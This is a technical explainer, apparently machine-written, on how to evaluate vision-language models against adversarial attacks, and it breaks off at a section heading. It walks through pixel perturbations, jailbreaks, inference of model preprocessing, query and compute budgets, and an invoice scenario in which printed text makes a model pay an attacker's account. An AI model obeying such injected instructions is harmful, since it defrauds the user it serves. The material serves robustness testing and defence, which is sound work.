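# Designing adversarial robustness evaluations for vision-language models

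## What is being tested, and against whom

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text and produces text or actions. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and operate computer screens. An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how a VLM behaves when someone chooses the input to make it fail, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures how often it answers correctly on the kind of input users normally send. The result of an adversarial evaluation means little unless the tester specifies who chooses the input, what that person wants and how much they can change.

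A small firm might use a VLM to help pay its bills. An employee photographs a supplier's invoice for €1,480, and the model reads the supplier, the total and the bank account, then drafts a payment. A blurred photo or a dishonest supplier can make the payment wrong, but the two call for different tests.

### From photograph to payment

The phone saves the photograph as a compressed file. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, then resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in robustness research, pads every picture to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. An A4 page is 297 millimetres tall, so it gets about 1.1 pixels per millimetre, and a printed digit 2.5 millimetres high ends up under three pixels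 tall. At that size, €1,480 can become indistinguishable from €1,430 even without an attacker. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, notes that many models now accept variable resolutions, "supposedly" keeping the fine text that fixed-size resizing loses. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen family made this change with Qwen2-VL.

The model then cuts the grid into square patches; LLaVA-1.5 makes 24 rows of 24, or 576. A vision encoder, a neural network usually pretrained on captioned images, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers summarising what the patch shows. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the encoder, projector and language model as the typical components.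 According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors in Qwen2.5-VL join the language model's context like the vector of any other token (a word or piece of a word). The language model generates its output one token at a time, each depending on the picture, the question and the tokens already produced.

Models differ in how much they compress an image before it reaches the language model. Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which gives 784 tokens for an image of the same size by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the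 language model. A change to the image that survives one of these routes may be lost in another, so a robustness score reflects the preprocessing route as much as the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Most deployed systems have more parts than this. The output may be a command that other software carries out, here a payment order. A guard model, a separate classifier that can block content, may screen the VLM's inputs, its outputs, or both. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, warns that attackers can fool such detectors too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. The tester has to decide early whether to test the model or the whole system, because an attack that fools the model but is blocked by the guard counts as a success only in a test of the model.

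### Why pixels give an attacker room

An attacker can make far more unnoticed changes to an image than to a typed question. A 336 × 336 pixel image contains 338,688 color values. If the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps out of 255, each has up to 17 options, and most people would struggle to tell the resulting images apart. A typed question has perhaps twenty words, and swapping any of them is visible and usually changes the meaning.

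The attacker's larger advantage is being able to search with gradients. Pixel values come in steps fine enough to treat as continuous, so, as NIST notes, gradient methods apply to them directly. A gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower a chosen score, such as the probability of a wrong total. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights wᵢ, moving every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score would increase it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over small distances they often behave enough like them for this method to work.

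Text is discrete, with no intermediate value between "paid" and "unpaid". In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that one well-known gradient-guided attack on text takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. They consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable.

Attackers can also use images to do more than cause a wrong label. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, point out that an altered image can steer a model's answer while the text stays fluent and plausible. They trace the weakness mainly to the vision encoder. A weak encoder can affect several models because developers reuse encoders. Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2, for example, share one with about 417 million parameters. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal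 Large Language Models*, argue that a VLM inherits the adversarial weaknesses of the encoder it uses.

### Threat models and access

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one because a claim of robustness is otherwise either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits can always replace the picture with a different one.

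An evaluation first specifies the attacker's goal. NIST distinguishes attacks on availability (the system stops serving its users), integrity (it produces wrong or attacker-chosen output), privacy (it leaks information) and, for generative models, misuse (it produces what its owner tried to prevent). If the model is reading the total on an invoice, an untargeted integrity attack succeeds with any wrong total, while a targeted one succeeds only if the model reads the figure the attacker chose, such as €7,480. The evaluation also specifies the attacker's capability, which covers what they can alter, such as the image file, the paper invoice or the typed question, and the limits on pixel changes, queries and computation.

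The terms for an attacker's knowledge of the model can cause confusion. A white-box attacker has access to the weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has access only to inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues subdivide black-box access, because an attacker who sees the probability of each possible token learns much more per query than one who sees only the finished reply. Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box, and it fits VLMs well because a closed product may contain a public encoder. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mixture.

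These labels describe the attacker's access to the model, not what the attacker knows about the defence. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence, and it may be white-box or black-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model, often with full access, and then uses it on another. Malik and colleagues call one of their settings "black-box" because the attacker does not know which random transformations the user applies to the image, although the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. In the terms used here, that is white-box access with a non-adaptive attack, so the label alone would mislead readers about what the defence was tested against.

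Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. The design will leak, so security should depend only on keeping the key secret, since its owner can replace it. A system that withstands a thorough white-box attack should also withstand weaker attackers, but withstanding weaker attackers does not show that it would withstand a white-box attack.

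### Five kinds of stress on one invoice

The model can mishandle the invoice in at least five ways. One is unintended natural corruption, as when the employee's hand shakes while taking the photo and the model reads €1,430. Another is an optimised perturbation, in which someone who handles the file shifts its pixel values by amounts too small to see until the model reads €7,480. A third is image-borne prompt injection, in which a supplier prints an instruction on the page telling the software to pay a different account. This works because, as NIST observes, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

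The employee can also be the attacker. If the employee uses the picture to get help forging invoices after the model has refused the same typed request, that is a jailbreak. If the employee tries to get the model to reveal another client's bank details, the developer's confidential instructions or evidence that a given invoice was in the training data, that is an extraction or privacy attack.

| Kind of stress | Who supplies the input | Who bears the harm | What limits the attacker | What counts as success |
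|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | The user, by accident | The user | There is no attacker; the tester sets the type and severity of the damage | The model is right on the clean image and wrong on the degraded one |
| Optimised perturbation | Anyone able to alter the image | The user, or whoever relies on the answer | Budgets for pixel changes, queries and computation | A wrong answer, or the particular answer the attacker wanted |
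| Image-borne prompt injection | A third party, through content the user passes on | The user | Control of the image but not of the user's question | The model obeys the third party against the user's wishes |
| Jailbreak | The user | Mostly people outside the conversation | The interface, its guard models and the query budget | The user gets content that the developer wants the model to refuse |
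| Extraction or privacy attack | The user, or an outsider with query access | The people in the data, or the model's owner | The number of queries and how much each reply reveals | The attacker learns protected information more reliably than by guessing |

The rows are organized by people and harms rather than techniques, because the same invisible change to pixels could produce a wrong total, carry an instruction or weaken a refusal. These cases can be distinguished only by the relation between attacker and victim. Definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection vary. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats jailbreaking as the special case of prompt injection in which the user writes the input. Nasr and colleagues separate the two by whether the attacker defeats the designer's intent or the user's. Both definitions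 classify the invoice example the same way. Training-time poisoning, to which Jain and colleagues assign 11 of their 65 works, needs a different kind of experiment because the tester has to control the data and retrain the model.

### Sampling failures and searching for them

To test robustness to natural corruption, a tester can photograph a few hundred invoices in bad light and average the model's results. This measures average-case performance, and more samples improve the estimate. Worst-case performance depends on whether any permitted input causes a failure, and random sampling is a poor way to find one. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it might find it quickly.

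Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly after the permitted attacks. It averages over invoices, using the worst permitted version of each. Nobody can check every version, so the tester searches for ones that make the model fail. If the search finds them for 30 of 100 invoices, true robust accuracy is at most 70%, and it may be lower because a better search might find them for 60.

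A fixed test set contains attacks collected beforehand. Goel and colleagues, for example, score a system on ordinary hazardous prompts, score it again after applying publicly known jailbreaks, and report the drop as a "Resilience Gap". Such a test is cheap and repeatable, and every system faces the same attacks, but those attacks aren't tailored to the system being tested.

A model-in-the-loop evaluation uses the tested system's responses or gradients to build or refine each attack. If the goal is to make the system misreport the invoice total, one pass runs as follows:

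1. **Propose.** A program makes an altered copy of the photograph that stays within the perturbation budget.
2. **Query.** It sends the copy through the complete system, resizing and guard models included, and deducts one call from the query budget.
3. **Score.** A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack reached its goal. Here a rule can compare the extracted total with €1,480. The search also needs a finer signal than yes or no, such as the probability of the correct digit, if the access level reveals it.
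4. **Update.** The program keeps the change if the score improved and drops it otherwise. With white-box access it can compute the next change from the gradient.
5. **Stop.** The loop ends at the first success or when a budget runs out, and the tester records how many calls it took.

Results should include the stopping rule, because a table that lists only "0% success" doesn't show whether the attack stopped after 100 queries or 100,000. Nasr and colleagues describe iterative attacks as a four-step loop that covers gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search algorithms and human attackers. For the human attacks, they ran an online competition with over 500 participants. They used such attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

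### How the field reached its guidelines

Much of this method comes from a decade of failed defences. NIST dates the earliest work on adversarial attacks to 1988 and the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to find adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group showed that small changes to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Faster and stronger attacks followed, along with many proposed defences.

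Few of the defences lasted. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported attacks on seven of them and complained that authors used "white-box" and related terms for different threat models. Carlini's slides in *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* list defences from successive conferences, starting in 2016, and mark each one "broken". Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection in *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research* (2018), arguing that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

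The 2019 guidelines answer the first complaint and part of the second. Carlini and colleagues concede that a limit on pixel changes is a poor match for real threats, and that passing such a test does not imply safety against realistic attackers. They defend the test because failing it almost certainly implies weakness. This reasoning seems right for the dishonest supplier, who can print whatever he likes on the page and has no reason to keep his changes invisible.

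On the first complaint, their advice is more practical. They ask authors to state the threat model, attack the full defence adaptively, report accuracy on clean inputs, and release code and models. (Athalye and his co-authors had spent five times longer rebuilding other people's defences than attacking them.) They also list checks that catch a faulty attack. A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate. Doubling the number of iterations should not raise it; if it does, the search stopped too early. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the defence is probably masking its gradients, which hides the weak points from the search without removing them. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey, so if a defence still scores above chance at that budget, its test has a bug.

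The checklist comes with a warning that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could satisfy every item. It was also written for classifiers, whose labels software can compare. A VLM replies in sentences, so someone has to decide whether, for example, a reply with the right total but the wrong bank account counts as a failure.

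## Budgets for pixels, queries and compute

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. It depends on how far the tester lets the image change, how many calls the attacker may make to the system, and how much computation the search may use.

### Measuring a change to an image

Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to an image, with one number δᵢ for each of its n color values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A norm reduces δ to a single size. Most evaluations use one of these:

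- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. Under a bound of ε, the attacker may alter every value in the picture, each by at most ε.
- The L2 norm is √(Σδᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the two images. The attacker may spread the change thinly or concentrate it.
- The L0 norm counts what changes at all, usually in pixels, and puts no limit on how much each pixel changes. A patch attack adds the condition that the altered pixels form one block, as a sticker on the invoice would.

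Papers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the highest pixel value in an ordinary image file. An ε of 4/255 allows a change of four steps, or 1.6% of the range, and 8/255 allows eight steps, or 3.1%.

An L∞ bound of ε allows an L2 distance of at most ε√n, reached when all n values in the image change by the full ε. A 336 × 336 color image has 338,688 values, whose square root is about 582, so ε = 4/255 allows an L2 distance of up to about 9.1 and ε = 8/255 up to about 18.3.

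A limit on the change to each pixel implies an L2 limit, but the reverse does not hold. An attacker with an L2 budget of 9.1 and no other limit could turn 27 black pixels white. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution, where the printed digits are tiny, that is enough to change the 1 in €1,480 to a 7. A faint haze over the whole page can have the same L2 distance.

L2 budgets also depend on image size. An L∞ budget of ε = 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 24 on the 896 × 896 images that Gemma 3 takes, and up to about 95 on a 12-megapixel phone photo. Using an L2 budget from a paper on small images to test phone photos therefore makes the attacker much weaker.

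### Where the bound applies

The software decodes and resizes the invoice file, then normalizes the image by shifting and rescaling its color values. The gradient is easiest to use on the normalized image, but the attacker usually controls only the file.

Resizing can destroy a perturbation. If software shrinks a 4,032-pixel-wide photo to 336 pixels, each new pixel blends about 144 old ones, and a pattern that alternates between +ε and −ε nearly cancels out. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports an attack on Qwen-VL that succeeded 92% of the time on untransformed images. The success rate fell noticeably after resizing or cropping and was low after blurring or JPEG compression, but mild random noise had little effect. A tester who adds the perturbation after resizing or compression measures an attack that someone supplying the original image could not carry out.

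An attacker who knows the preprocessing can plan for it. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred the hidden settings of commercial models by asking them to count the cells in colored grids. Accuracy collapsed whenever the cell borders lined up with those of the model's patches, and the researchers inferred the patch size from the spacing of these collapses. They concluded that GPT-4o resized every image to 512 × 512 pixels, while Claude 3.7 kept roughly the original resolution.

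They then built perturbations on three open encoders at ε = 8/255. They applied the bound to the submitted image and simulated the inferred resizing inside the search. Over 1,000 images, targeted success on GPT-4o rose from 78.5% to 86.5%. A version of the attack aimed at Claude 3.7 raised targeted success on that model from 13.5% to 18.5%. The search also optimized each image to fail on the other company's model, so these gains do not isolate the value of knowing the pipeline. They do show that a resizing step can make two evaluations with the same ε and target differ by several points.

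Rounding matters most at small budgets. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, tested seven L∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.005. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit file is 1/255, or about 0.0039. An attacker who had to save the image in that format could change nothing at the four smallest budgets and could move each value by only one step at the other three, so the seven budgets would reduce to two distinct cases. Their published algorithm has no rounding step. That suits their purpose, which is to study how perturbations travel through a network when the attacker has full access to it, but the results do not apply to an attacker who uploads a file.

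Testers can also get the bound wrong by applying it after normalization. CLIP, a widely used family of encoders, divides color values by about 0.27 before processing them. If a tester applies ε = 4/255 after that division, the bound is only about a quarter as large in the original pixel values. The safest practice is to set the bound on the file the attacker submits, save and reload the attacked image, measure the perturbation's norm again, and only then run the image through the full system.

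### Why to test several values of ε

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested attacks on four open VLMs at three budgets. The targeted attacks tried to make the models describe each of 1,000 photographs as if it were another photograph, chosen at random.

| Targeted success at | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
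|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 9.2% | 41.2% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| ε = 0.10 | 20.9% | 47.1% | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| ε = 0.20 | 25.0% | 45.9% | 29.5% | 1.6% |

At ε = 0.05, FastVLM looks almost three times as vulnerable as Qwen2.5-VL, but at 0.20 the two are close, so testing at either budget alone would mislead someone choosing between them. Granite looks slightly less vulnerable at the largest budget, which breaks the rule from Carlini and colleagues' checklist that a larger budget should never help the defender. The drop is within the variation between runs, but it could also mean that 50 iterations were too few for the attack to use the larger budget.

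When any wrong description counted as success, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on every model at every budget. Even the smallest budget, about 13 steps out of 255, was too large to separate the models. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose their range more carefully, searching for a lower end at which the models' answers stayed close to the originals and an upper end at which the attacks clearly differed. A useful sweep includes a budget at which the attack mostly fails, one at which it mostly succeeds, and a budget of zero to check that the scoring works.

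### What a norm misses

A small norm is an imperfect proxy for an unnoticeable change, because visibility also depends on where in the image the change falls. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche et al., 2025) uses perturbations to hide chosen objects from VLMs for privacy. In its example images, the changes are easy to see on uniform areas and hard to see on textured ones. An invoice is mostly plain white, so a perturbation that goes unnoticed in a photograph of a forest may be visible on an invoice at the same ε.

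They also compared an L∞ limit of 0.2 with no limit at all, using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. In attacks on BLIP2-T5, SSIM was 0.80 with the limit and 0.89 without it. For Instruct-BLIP, it was 0.64 with the limit and 0.86 without it. The images with bounded perturbations were therefore less similar to the originals by this measure. They attribute this to image texture and suggest that a high limit can push the search toward poor solutions. Their search also stops once the model no longer detects the object, which may have kept the unlimited changes small. With a tighter limit of 20/255, SSIM rose to about 0.94, but the models still found the object 31% to 40% of the time. These results give reason to doubt that the norm measures how visible a change is, but SSIM is an automatic score and was not checked against human viewers, so they don't show that it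 is a better measure.

A norm bound is close to useless for limiting readable text. Ordinary black print changes pixel values by nearly the full range, which exceeds any common ε, yet it does not look suspicious on an invoice. An attacker limited to ε = 8/255 can still write very pale grey words on white paper that a person may overlook and a model may read. A test of instructions hidden in images therefore needs other limits, such as on the text's area, contrast and position on the page.

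### Success within k attempts

Most models generate text partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. Attack success rate (ASR) at k is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model refuses 99 times and complies once, the attack on that goal counts as successful in ASR at 100.

If every attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how a larger budget can make an unchanged attack look stronger. With p = 0.01, the chance of success rises from 1% with one attempt to 63% with 100 attempts.

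This calculation is often misapplied to a whole benchmark, where goals differ in difficulty. Two models might each fail on 1% of single attempts. On model A, every goal has p = 0.01. On model B, a tenth of the goals have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0.

| Attempts per goal (k) | ASR at k, model A | ASR at k, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
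| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10.0% |

A and B have the same ASR when each goal is attempted once, but a persistent attacker achieves almost every goal on A and only a tenth of them on B. For a given average success rate p, ASR at k is highest when every goal has the same chance of success per attempt, so putting p into the formula gives an upper limit on ASR at k.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for differences between goals by modeling their success probabilities as a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and extrapolating to larger budgets. A Beta distribution gives no goal a success probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every goal will be achieved with enough attempts. That would be right for model A but badly wrong for model B, and a tester with only ten attempts per goal may be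 unable to tell which case applies.

A tester who has stored M replies for a goal, s of them successful, can calculate ASR at any smaller k without new queries. The chance that a random selection of k replies contains a success is 1 − C(M − s, k)/C(M, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes among 100 replies, this chance is about 19% for k = 10. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the formula describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. In one part of the study, 100 attempts used the same prompt on a model with randomness switched off, so they varied only through small numerical effects of how the server groups requests. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts; a ratio near 1 means the attempts were different.

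A report also has to define an attempt. The notation in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) separates N variants of a prompt from M replies to each variant. A hundred variants with one reply each and one variant with a hundred replies both use 100 calls, but the first varies the prompt and the second resamples the model's replies to the same prompt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed, instead of at least one, which measures how reliable an attack is. For an attack that works 90% of the time, the any-success rate over ten independent attempts is practically 100% and the all-success rate is 35%.

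Attacks that use repeated attempts also need to be compared with simply repeating the original request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the text model Llama 2-7B 100 times each, with no jailbreak and at a common default setting for randomness. Their stricter judge, a language model following written criteria, counted no successes on single attempts, but after 100 attempts it counted successes for 50% of the requests. A rough manual review put that figure at 42%. An attack that reaches 50% at k = 100 on this model therefore does no better than repeating the requests without a jailbreak.

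The judge's mistakes accumulate as the model's do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly robust model will appear to fail on 63% of goals after 100 attempts at each. Nguyen and colleagues advise validating the judge on the complete procedure, including the step that picks the best of many replies.

### What counts as a query

Papers count queries differently. Nasr and colleagues' figure of 256,000 queries for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided text attack, includes every candidate the attack tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts each GCG step as one query, although its version runs 128 candidates through the model per step. A ten-step attack therefore uses 10 queries by the second method and at least 1,280 by the first.

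Several kinds of call need their own line in the results:

- Calls to the target include failures, restarts and parallel searches. Five searches of 100 calls each use 500 calls, even if the tester reports only the best one.
- Judge calls count against the attacker if the search uses the verdicts to choose its next move. If the judge only scores the finished attack, they are a cost of the evaluation.
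- Calls to a surrogate, the stand-in model on which an attacker builds a transfer attack, cost computation but never reach the target's owner, who cannot limit or notice them.
- Probing calls come before the attack. Hu and colleagues used about 48,000 queries to map one model's preprocessing. They report that the pattern shows with a sixth as many images, for about $10 to $50.

The threat model determines which of these budgets should be large. A supplier gets one call per invoice but can practice on an open model for weeks, so a test of this attack needs k = 1 and a large surrogate budget. An employee attempting a jailbreak can try a hundred times in an afternoon, so a test of that attack needs a large query budget.

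Unequal budgets can decide which attack looks best. On the text model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues measured 32% success for a fixed fictional template that got one reply per goal, and 64% for a method that repeatedly rewrote the request and could collect up to 25 replies. When they allowed each method at most five replies, the template succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. Rewriting also had only one of its five starting points in the second test, so the number of replies does not explain the whole reversal. Even at equal reply counts, rewriting used extra model calls to compose and check its prompts, so a full comparison must also measure computation.

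### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, the forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes gradients, is usually counted as about twice that, so a full gradient step takes about 6NL FLOPs.

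By this formula, "one query" can take very different amounts of compute. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs) to write a 250-token reply. One GCG step on the same model, with 128 candidates of about 100 tokens each plus the gradient, uses about 210 TFLOPs.

For each query budget, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the share of goals achieved and the average compute used per goal, stopping each search at its first success. They plot one against the other to get a risk-compute curve, then use it to find the compute to 50% risk, the average compute per goal at which half the goals are achieved. They tested ten text-only models on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with ten random seeds and at most ten steps per attack. The table gives the compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs, for six of the models.

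| Target model | Gradient search (GCG) | Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Random templates (JailBroken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, after all training stages | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

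GCG, the gradient attack, needs 20 times as much compute against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5B version, but the template attack needs only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose whichever attack needs less compute, so the larger model is less well protected than the GCG column suggests. Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. Both methods that write natural language needed somewhat more compute, but GCG, which had never reached 50% on the original model, got there with 189 TFLOPs. The paper suggests that the safety training used natural-language attacks and left the model unprepared for GCG's odd strings. Tulu3 became easier to break in the stages after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies).

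"Not reached" means only that the attack did not get there within ten steps, whereas GCG's original recipe runs for 500. The compute totals also include the judge, an 8B model that rereads every exchange. At the lengths the paper gives, one judge call takes about 32 TFLOPs, while a 0.5B target takes 0.25 TFLOPs to write its reply. Almost all of the template attack's measured compute on the smallest model therefore goes to judging, which an attacker who reads the replies himself would not need. Including this fixed amount also makes the increase in compute with model size look smaller than it is. The conclusion that model size does little to stop template attacks still holds, because their success rate after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%.

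The absolute values don't quite fit the formula either. A single GCG step on an 8B model should take over 200 TFLOPs, but the paper reports 59 TFLOPs for 50% risk on the untuned Tulu3 model. The ratios between models are safer to use than the totals.

### The same accounting for a VLM

The compute an attack requires depends on the number of tokens, which images increase, and on how much of the model the attacker runs. For a 7B language model like the one in LLaVA-1.5, with 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, one gradient step takes 6 × 7 billion × 640 FLOPs, or about 27 TFLOPs, and 100 steps take about 2,700 TFLOPs. The attacker can instead target only the vision encoder's output, without running the language model during the search. For an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters and 576 patches, 100 steps take about 100 TFLOPs, roughly 1/26 as much.

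Both figures are approximate. An attack through the whole model must also backpropagate through the encoder, which adds about 4%. However, the 6NL rule overestimates the compute for both attacks because it comes from training, which also computes gradients for the weights. An attack that leaves the weights fixed needs closer to 4NL, which lowers the two figures to about 1,800 and 70 TFLOPs. The ratio between them stays about the same.

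Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues give FLOP counts for attacks on three VLMs, and their LLaVA-1.5 figures are close to these estimates for a single gradient step. Here are their costs for an attack on the model's final answer and for the cheapest attack on its internal features:

| Model | Attack on the final answer | Cheapest feature attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 26.9 TFLOPs | 1.1 TFLOPs | 24 |
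| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 26.9 TFLOPs | 6.1 TFLOPs | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 19.6 TFLOPs | 10.1 TFLOPs | 1.9 |

The saving varies so much because compute depends on the number of patches or tokens processed as well as the number of parameters. Gemma 3's encoder holds only a tenth of the model's parameters, but it processes 16 patches for every token it passes on. The encoder alone uses about 10 TFLOPs per step, which leaves much less to save. A tester therefore can't estimate the saving from the encoder's share of the parameters.

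Zini and colleagues measured how much memory and time an attack saves by targeting only the vision encoder. On the two models they tested, memory use fell from 44–47% of the GPU's capacity to 13–16%. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image on one H100 GPU, while the attack through the full model ran for over 20 minutes without succeeding. That gap is at least twelvefold, but it compares a completed attack with one that was still unsuccessful. The encoder holds 18% of this model's parameters and processes four patches for every image token that reaches the language model, so each encoder-only step should save only about half the computation. The rest of the time gap must come from how many steps each search needs and how efficiently each one runs.

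The measurements support the direction of the estimate but not its size. They also show why evaluators should report time and hardware as well as FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count does not depend on the GPU or the software, but they concede that it ignores memory, delays and how well the work can run in parallel.

### Should a test limit the attacker's computation?

Nasr and colleagues think a test of a defense should assume an attacker with large computing resources, because they want to know whether the defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some security rests on computation, as cryptography does, but they distinguish a problem beyond any existing technology from one that takes a few days of GPU time. In their view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

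Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the work factor, security engineers' term for the effort needed to break a system. They argue that real attackers have limited money, and that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker gains from it. Since perfect robustness is out of reach, defenders should therefore aim to make attacks too expensive. They blame the misleading test results that Nasr and colleagues exposed on evaluations that did not fully account for costs.

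The two groups are answering different questions. If a developer claims that a defense stops an attack, the test should follow Nasr and colleagues, because a success at any budget an attacker could realistically have refutes the claim. If a company is choosing between two imperfect models, or deciding whether a filter is worth its price, it needs a curve of attack success against attack budget, because knowing that both options can be broken doesn't help it decide.

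However, curves showing the resources an attack needs have a weakness that supports Nasr and colleagues' position. They reflect only the best attack the tester tried, and a better attack can lower the estimate at any time. Someone who tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B using only attacks through the full model might have reported that 20 minutes of GPU time was not enough, when an attack by another route needed only 100 seconds. Cryptographers trust their estimates of the work an attack requires because many people have spent years trying to reduce them, but no VLM defense has had that scrutiny.

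The measured compute requirements are also small. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed three to ten GPU-hours to run GCG on 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. If a data-center GPU sustains 400 TFLOPs per second, the 100-step attack on a 7B VLM takes about seven seconds, and that GPU could run nearly 13,000 of them in a day. An attacker can also reuse a result. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized text on a small open model (Qwen2.5-0.5B according to their results, though their methods section names a different one) and achieved 15% of their goals on the larger Qwen3-8B. Average compute per goal overstates what an attacker needs if they can build an attack once and use it on many victims.

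A tester can serve both purposes by running each attack until more computation stops helping, then publishing the whole curve and the point where the search ended. Readers can answer Nasr and colleagues' question from the far end of the curve, and buyers can read the cost of an attack from the rest. That cost will rarely reassure the firm with the invoice, because a supplier who gets €7,480 paid instead of €1,480 gains €6,000, far more than a few minutes of rented GPU time costs.

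## Natural corruption: failure without an attacker

Most misread invoices will result from a shaky hand, poor light or a messaging app that compresses the photo, rather than from a dishonest supplier. Nobody chooses these flaws to fool the model, so searching for the worst possible blur would exaggerate the firm's risk. The firm needs to know the model's average accuracy on the photos it will receive. If a share w of the photos has a given flaw, and the model reads a share A of those correctly, the expected accuracy is the sum of w × A over all flaws, counting "no flaw" as one of them.

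Testers still measure each flaw separately, because the mix of flaws differs between users and each flaw damages an image in a different way. Blur removes fine detail, noise adds random variation, and fog or snow lowers contrast and hides parts of the scene. JPEG compression discards detail, rotation moves the content without blurring it, and resampling recalculates the pixels on a new grid. With separate results, a firm that switches from phones to a scanner can reweight them without repeating the test.

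### Measuring the loss

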